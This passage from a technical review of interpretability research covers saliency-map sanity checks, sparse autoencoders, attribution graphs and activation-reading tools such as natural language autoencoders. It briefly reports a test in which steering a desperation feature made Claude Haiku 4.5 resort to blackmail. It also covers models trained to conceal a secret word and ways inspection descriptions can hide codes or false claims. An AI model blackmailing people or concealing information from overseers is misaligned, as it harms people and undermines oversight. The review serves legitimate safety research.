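| GradCAM | Combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | The map changed |
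| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the layers | The map stayed almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | The map stayed almost the same |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The map looked similar, but its signs changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the pixel values | The map looked similar, but its signs changed |

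The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that finds sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Someone who sees the outline of a boat in such a map may conclude that the network responded to the boat, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

The two-pixel network 3x₁ + 4x₂ shows how the mixed results arise. For the photograph (1, 0), multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, 0). If the weights change to −2 and 5, the product is (−2, 0). The dark pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map keeps the shape of the photograph, and only the sign shows that the network has changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that, for the ImageNet classifier, the correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs but stayed high when they ignored them.

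"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests visualisation methods on networks trained with randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the labels no longer depended on the digits' shapes.

### What later work disputed

Critics mostly accepted that a saliency map should depend on the network, but questioned whether the test measures this properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of pictures. In a picture of a single digit, the correct map highlights the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else, so its map can match the trained network's even if the method works.

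Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from a particular group. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random network. The method did as well as the plain gradient, which had passed the original test. They concluded that the original test may be too weak to show which method is better.

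Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. A map of pure noise scores extremely well because it is unrelated to any other map, so the test favours noisy methods. Randomising the last layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, and an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer barely changes the output, and a map that hardly changes may be correct.

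Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a measure that blurs the parts of an image a map marks as important and records how far the class score falls. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this measure, despite failing the randomisation test. Blurring is also flawed, because it produces unnatural images. Binder and colleagues recommend the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. They also report Sundararajan and Taly's finding that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the map keeps the signs of its values.

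Researchers still use the randomisation test, and its results still depend on the explanation method, the similarity measure and which layers are randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied it to LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole patches of an image. The ranking of pixels changed a lot, but the maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 on a measure of local shapes because the patches come from the image, not the network. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, used 40 images to test SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a photograph. The correlation with the original map was still 0.75 after the final classifier was randomised and 0.81 after the next block was too. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only once earlier blocks were also randomised. GradCAM's correlation fell to 0.39 after only the classifier was randomised.

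Researchers now seem to regard the test as useful for rejecting a method but not for approving one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as an additional diagnostic while citing its shortcomings. Other inspection tools now have similar checks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a way to read concepts from a model's neurons. It requires two tests of whether the arithmetic or the sampling alone could have produced a reading, and rejects the reading if either test fails. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights.

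## Can a language model be broken down into features and circuits?

Many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so describing one unit at a time gives limited insight. Most newer tools instead search for a *direction*, a combination of a layer's activations that represents one concept.

The simplest of these tools is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects texts with and without some concept and records z, the list of activations that the model produces at one point while processing each text. The researcher then trains a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. (Here w·z is the sum of the products of matching entries.) Probes take little compute and often work well, but they find only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

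### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites z as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the items in the dictionary *features* and hope that each one stands for a single concept. The *encoder* computes how strongly each feature is present, and the *decoder* adds the features back together:

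fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·z + bᵢ)

ẑ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights for it. Training chooses all the d's, e's and b's to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the sum of the squared differences between z and its copy. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which increases the loss when many features are used, and λ sets its weight.

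Suppose z has only two numbers, but the model uses three concepts with these directions: boat (1, 0), car (−0.6, 0.8) and dog (−0.6, −0.8). Neither number has a single meaning, since the first is positive for boats and negative for both cars and dogs. Let the dictionary contain these three directions, with each eᵢ equal to dᵢ and every bᵢ equal to zero. A text about a boat produces z = (2, 0). The encoder gives 2 for boat and max(0, −1.2) = 0 for car and dog, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all from the penalty.

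Without the penalty, other descriptions would be just as good. For example, 3.2 × boat + 1 × car + 1 × dog also adds up to (2, 0), but its penalty is 0.52. The penalty also distorts the reading slightly. Lowering the boat activation from 2 to 1.95 adds a small error but reduces the penalty by more, so the loss falls to 0.1975 and training moves towards the less accurate value.

The method works best when few concepts are present at once. If a text is about a boat and a car, each with strength 2, then z = (0.8, 1.6). The encoder gives only 0.8 for each, and the decoder returns (0.32, 0.64), less than half the true values. Other encoder weights would fix this pair but make the result for a boat and a dog worse. Real models have thousands of numbers in z instead of two, which leaves much more room for different concepts, but their autoencoders still make errors.

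### Labels and steering

A trained dictionary consists only of numbers, so researchers have to label its features. They collect the texts that activate a feature most, and a person or another language model describes what these texts have in common. Researchers can then score the description with a method called fuzzing. They mark words in further examples, choosing words where the feature was active in some examples and words where it was inactive in others. A language model then tries to identify the correctly marked examples using the description.

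A label written from the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports scores on random fragments of text. Labels can also be wrong in other ways. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds numbers. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active, which exposed numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

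Researchers use *steering* to test whether a feature affects the model's output. They change the feature's activation, pass the altered z to the later layers, and see whether the output changes. In the example, replacing boat with car means subtracting 2 × (1, 0) from z and adding 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which gives (−1.2, 1.6). If the model would have written "harbour" but now writes "garage", replacing the boat direction with the car direction caused the change.

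Features with almost the same label can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seem to stand for the colour green and are active when a model answers what colour grass is. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to be about the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

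They then tested how well descriptions predict such effects. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature most. The score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the output words and later features that each one promotes. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and they come from only ten groups, which the researchers chose to be confusing. But an alignment check could easily require telling similar features apart too. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

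### How to build an attribution graph

Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not what activated the feature or how the effect reached the output. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these steps for one prompt. Each layer of a transformer has an *attention* part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the list for each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph as follows:

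1. *Replace.* They train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of copying its own input. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. *Correct.* They run the original model on the prompt and record its *attention patterns*, which set how much each token draws on the others. They keep these fixed and add an *error term* wherever the substitute's output differs from the MLP's. On this prompt, the corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model.
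3. *Trace.* With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and the weight from it is 1.5, it contributes 3. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.
4. *Prune.* Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program keeps the parts with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.
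5. *Test.* They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The test is necessary because the substitute is only approximate. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute without corrections predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts excluded those where the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The corrections remove the remaining differences on a given prompt, but the substitute may still reach the output differently from the model.

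### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might have first identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

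The graph showed both a two-step path and a direct one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced something other than a capital.

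They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

The intervention used to test a graph holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the predicted effects there are bound to appear and aren't evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effect on other features with the influence the graph had predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they changed activations in both the corrected substitute and the original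 model, the effects were similar one layer later and became less similar over many layers.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even for these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

The error terms are one reason. They influence later features, but the graph contains no arrows into them and nobody can say what they represent, so tracing stops at them. In one example, the model refused a request for password-stealing software disguised by odd spelling and capital letters, the kind of prompt an attacker would write. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. They suggest that the substitute does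 poorly on such prompts because they are unlike its training data.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves other steps out of the graph. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to features on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option, because it did so through attention. A graph also shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features are inactive, and has to add them to the graph by hand.

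Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but the graph then accounts for still less of the computation. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features account for all the important inputs to each node. The default pruning setting left a 55-node graph that scored 0.70, and a 27-node version scored 0.58.

### Comparison with simple probes

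Researchers can also judge these tools by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested on different kinds of prompts from those they had used to build the detectors, because a practical detector must handle new kinds of requests. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

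In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion. They found that simple methods without autoencoders did about as well at finding misleading correlations and faulty data, tasks for which autoencoders had at first looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error, which researchers have often used to compare autoencoders, may be a poor guide to their usefulness on such tasks.

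Defenders can reply that these tasks favour probes, because somebody had already named the concept and labelled the examples, whereas a dictionary is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues, defending their own method, accept that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis but expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder. Kantamneni and colleagues also cannot rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for autoencoders depend on discoveries that simpler methods would have missed. If a developer already knows which harmful behaviour to look for, a probe is currently the better choice.

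### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave sparse autoencoders the kind of test Adebayo and colleagues had devised for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on normal versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on versions with random weights. In a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

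The labels for the random models scored almost as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the largest model, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction errors also looked broadly similar. In smaller models, the labels for the random versions scored noticeably lower, and earlier research had found a clear difference in single-layer models.

A random network can produce good labels because its input already has structure. In the example with boats, a layer that multiplies z by a random table of numbers M turns 2 × boat into 2 × M(boat). The direction changes, but each concept still has its own direction and few are active at a time, so an autoencoder can find them. In a language model, the easiest structure to find is the words themselves. A feature that responds only to the word "boat" gets an accurate label and a high score, even if training taught the model nothing about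 boats. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks can preserve such structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains their main result.

Heap and colleagues also offer the best defence of autoencoders. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those features stood for more abstract concepts. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders did pick up something that training had produced, but the usual scores did not reflect it. The result means that a high average label score is weak evidence that anyone has found what the model learned to compute, though they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models.

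### More than one explanation

The dictionary also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as how many features to include. For example, the text about a boat and a car has z = (0.8, 1.6). The three original features describe it exactly as 2 × boat + 2 × car, at a penalty of 0.4. A larger dictionary could include a fourth feature with direction (0.45, 0.89), which describes the same text with a single activation of about 1.79, at a penalty of about 0.18. If boats and cars often appear together, training will favour this fourth feature, and someone might label it "ferry terminal". Both descriptions reproduce z, so an inspector can't tell from z alone whether the model uses two concepts here or one.

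This also happens with real models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku write the word "during". They found twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, but no feature was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as they made the dictionary larger.

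The circuits researchers find depend on the features they use. Ameisen and colleagues compared their substitute model with a simpler one that has a separate transcoder for each layer. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in their substitute and 3.7 in the simpler one. On a prompt asking which country has Copenhagen as its capital, the simpler substitute showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which theirs reduced to features in the first layer. The simpler substitute also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the shorter graph did not show. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the model.

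Defenders can accept more than one correct dictionary, because two descriptions may both be accurate at different levels of detail, and some conclusions hold for either. The experiment that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento used whole groups of features, so its result depends little on how finely the dictionary divides "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues use such groups for this reason and expect better dictionaries to contain concepts at several levels. But researchers currently form the groups by hand, and claims about individual features or exact paths are less secure than claims about groups.

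### Paraphrases and proofs

Ladner and Althoff tested whether features survive changes of wording. If a sentence keeps its meaning, they argue, a robust model's most active features should stay mostly the same. They used sparse autoencoders for five small open models and transcoders for four of them, and compared the 20 most active features before and after three kinds of change. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number of different features in both lists together, so identical lists score 1. Averaged over layers, the results for autoencoders were:

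| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means that fewer than five did. Transcoders were more stable than autoencoders in GPT-2 and less stable in Gemma 2. These figures come from attacks, so a better attack might lower the overlap further.

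Ladner and Althoff's most striking example is weaker than it first appears, because there may be no sentence that produces the activations it relies on. In a sentence about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight most active features on "culture" concerned biology. After an attack that they present as a synonym swap, all four were gone from the top eight. But instead of just replacing "someone" with "somebody", they searched the region spanned by the activations that such replacements produce, and found a point where the biological features were suppressed.

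The features may also have changed because the model's behaviour did. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token 21% of the time. In those cases, an accurate tool should show a difference. The overlap figures therefore reflect both the model's fragility and the substitute's.

They separate the two by measuring how closely the substitute copies the model. They try to prove that for every z in a region, no entry of ẑ differs from the matching entry of z by more than some number δ. For transcoders, they compare the output with the MLP's instead.

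The two-number example shows how such a proof works. Suppose the first number lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1. The encoder's sum for car is −0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. This can't exceed −1.06, so the car feature stays at zero, and so does the dog feature by the same calculation. The decoder therefore returns the first number unchanged and zero for the second, so δ = 0.1 holds for every point in the region, including untested ones. If the region also contained (0.8, 1.6), δ would have to be at least 0.96.

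For an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could prove a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, but this is not very reassuring because the attacks on the input changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The bounds grew in later layers, and not only because the proofs were loose, since attacks found larger errors there too. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered its δ by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself.

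The proofs also cover one layer at a time. To join them into a proof for the whole model, every possible output of one layer must fall within the region covered for the next, and the regions are still too small for that. Interventions in the original model can confirm a finding from an attribution graph on a particular prompt, even if the substitute is inaccurate elsewhere. But a safety auditor who reads features on new prompts can't rely on that confirmation without repeating the interventions.

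### Which inputs the evidence covers

A label describes when a feature is active in some collection of texts. Successful steering shows that the feature's direction affects a particular output on the prompts the researchers tried. An attribution graph confirmed by interventions shows one route to the output on one prompt, but the model may have others, and in the Dallas example it had at least one. To say more about the learned function, an inspector needs a reason to think that the same features and connections matter on other inputs.

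For addition, researchers could check a feature on every input of interest, but most tasks have far too many inputs for this. They can also read the weights between features directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found many large weights between features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on ordinary text. They filtered them out by counting how often features are active together in a collection of texts. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it also made the result depend on that collection. The filter would also remove a connection that matters only on some unusual input.

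An inspector also can't tell from a dictionary which features it lacks. Suppose an inspector trains an autoencoder on the toy classifier's activations for hull, water and sticker, using the original photographs. The sticker activation is always 0 in these photographs, so the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly without a feature for the sticker. On a photograph with the sticker, it would miss that activation and the reconstruction error would jump. The jump could warn the inspector, but only once the sticker had appeared, and it would not explain what had caused the error.

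Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about using their method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They think the method may sometimes catch a problem, but that finding none would only slightly lower the probability that a model is dangerous, because there would be a good chance the method had missed one. Since May 2025, outside researchers have been able to try the method on open models with the tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

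## Can a model's activations be translated into words?

Somebody has to label a sparse autoencoder's features before they mean anything to a reader, but other tools translate activations directly into words. The simplest is the *logit lens*, which reuses the step where a language model scores possible next tokens. In that step, the model multiplies the final list of numbers in the residual stream by a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token's score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same weights to the list at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

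The logit lens gives a meaningful result only if the earlier layer uses its numbers in the same way as the last one. For example, a model might have two tokens, "spider" with weights (1, 0) and "ant" with weights (0, 1). A middle layer produces h = (0, 2), and later layers swap the two numbers to give (2, 0), so the model outputs "spider". But the logit lens, applied to (0, 2), gives "ant" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. In real models, the logit lens works reasonably well in the last few layers and worse in earlier ones.

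### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) corrects for what the later layers do. It uses the gradient to calculate how much a slight increase in each number in the middle layer would change each number in the final layer. It averages the resulting table, called a Jacobian, over many token positions in 1,000 prompts. The *Jacobian lens* multiplies h by the averaged table J before applying the token weights. In the example, J swaps the two numbers, so Jh is (2, 0) and the lens shows "spider".

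A table from a single prompt would also reflect how the model uses the activation in that prompt. Averaging across many contexts leaves mostly the words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The lens can therefore show a word that the model doesn't end up writing. An older method, the tuned lens, trains its conversion to match the model's output, and the researchers found that it tends to show the model's final answer early.

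One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider and ant components of the activation and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer became "6". (In the two-token example, the middle layer's direction for "spider" is (0, 1) and for "ant" is (1, 0), so the swap turns (0, 2) into (2, 0).)

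To test whether the spider direction simply contains a bit of the direction for "8", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the unspoken concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept of the animal before it computes the number of legs. On 50 prompts with an unspoken step, exchanging the unspoken concept produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

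The lens shows only concepts with single-token names, and in roughly the first third of the model it shows mostly noise. It also misses some information that the model uses. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, but the lens showed no numbers until a question required the count.

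### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to inspect. They put placeholder tokens in front of a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" and inserted the activations at those tokens. If v is the activation from the inspected model and g is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, they replaced g with

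g + ‖g‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The oracle thus receives the direction of v, scaled to a length it can handle.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The inspected model has been told to behave in some way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its tone or constraints.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true.
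- **Context prediction.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The correct answers all come from texts the researchers already had, because nobody knows enough about how the model computes to supply answers about that on the necessary scale. The oracle therefore learns to recover facts about the surrounding text, and may learn nothing else. If it can rebuild the text from the activations, it can answer like anyone who has read the text. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

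Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can extract information that isn't in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles' training had included no activations from models trained on the biographies, so they did extract something beyond the text. But most of their answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

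Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the problem comes partly from the training questions. If the activations don't contain the answer, training rewards the oracle for guessing. They had another language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from the activations for that text. On a scale where guessing scores 0, training on these questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

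Repeating a question also helps. On a task about secret words, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94.3% were right, but this excluded about four fifths of the items.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may produce a plausible guess without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the dictionary. One language model, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h and writes a description. Another,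 the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. The training objective is to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

Both start as copies of the inspected model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so training has two stages:

1. *Warm start.* Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
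2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate. Training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely, and moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to h.

The second stage needs reinforcement learning because text can't be changed in small steps, which is also an obstacle for feature visualisation. Suppose the activation h is (0.8, 0.6). From the description "a boat on water", the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.08. From "a vehicle", it produces (0, 1), a squared error of 0.80. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write "a boat on water" for this activation. A further penalty keeps its writing from changing too quickly and becoming unreadable.

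Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation. For example, if always guessing the average gave an average error of 1 and the reconstructor's average error were 0.08, the fraction would be 0.92. Real NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

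### Why reconstruction might show that a description is good

Nobody knows what an activation really contains, so researchers can't grade descriptions of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead counts a description as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. The reconstructor receives only the text, so anything it recovers about the activation beyond the average must come from the text. Descriptions are kept under 500 tokens and training uses longer contexts, so the verbaliser can't succeed just by copying out everything the model has read.

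Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether better reconstruction goes with more informative descriptions. They trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and tested them on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which the marked option is either always correct or always wrong, and the description should reveal which. Scores improved during training on all five tasks, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the score for the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

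Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that only read the input would probably do well on all these tasks, so the scores don't show that NLAs add anything to reading the text. The scores also don't support using reconstruction to compare NLAs, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained the smallest fraction of variance of the three but had the best results on four of the five tasks.

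A causal test provides better evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, and had the reconstructor produce an activation from each version. They then added the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes and the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

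That test supports the description's theme but not all of its contents. The description included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is nowhere in the prompt.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

If the verbaliser wrote "baking" whenever the activation stood for a boat, and the reconstructor learned to turn "baking" into that activation, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that reconstruction tests whether a sentence contains enough information to identify an activation, and a sentence can do that while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

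Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor apparently relies on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than on odd details of wording. These tests could still miss a code that uses one concept to stand for another. If a description said "baking" when the activation represented a boat, the French translation would preserve the error, and the reconstructor might still recover the boat activation.

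*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Anthropic's published code. The experimenters trained one NLA normally. For the warm start of another, they had Claude write false statements about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was true of the text.

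| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful as its reconstructions improved. One likely reason reconstruction can succeed despite false claims is that a few true words provide most of the information it needs. Even when told to be wrong, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token still reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the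 text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

Training did remove some useless content. When the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that helps to identify the activation doesn't have this disadvantage.

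The model was small and the experimenters used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false claims. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip works. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

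Other outside results are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference in activations between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA's description revealed the word for most of the altered models. Lin and Chanin (2026) offer public access to NLAs for two open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, they consider invented content a significant shortcoming and ask for evaluations that are hard to game.

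### Inventions, and how to check for them

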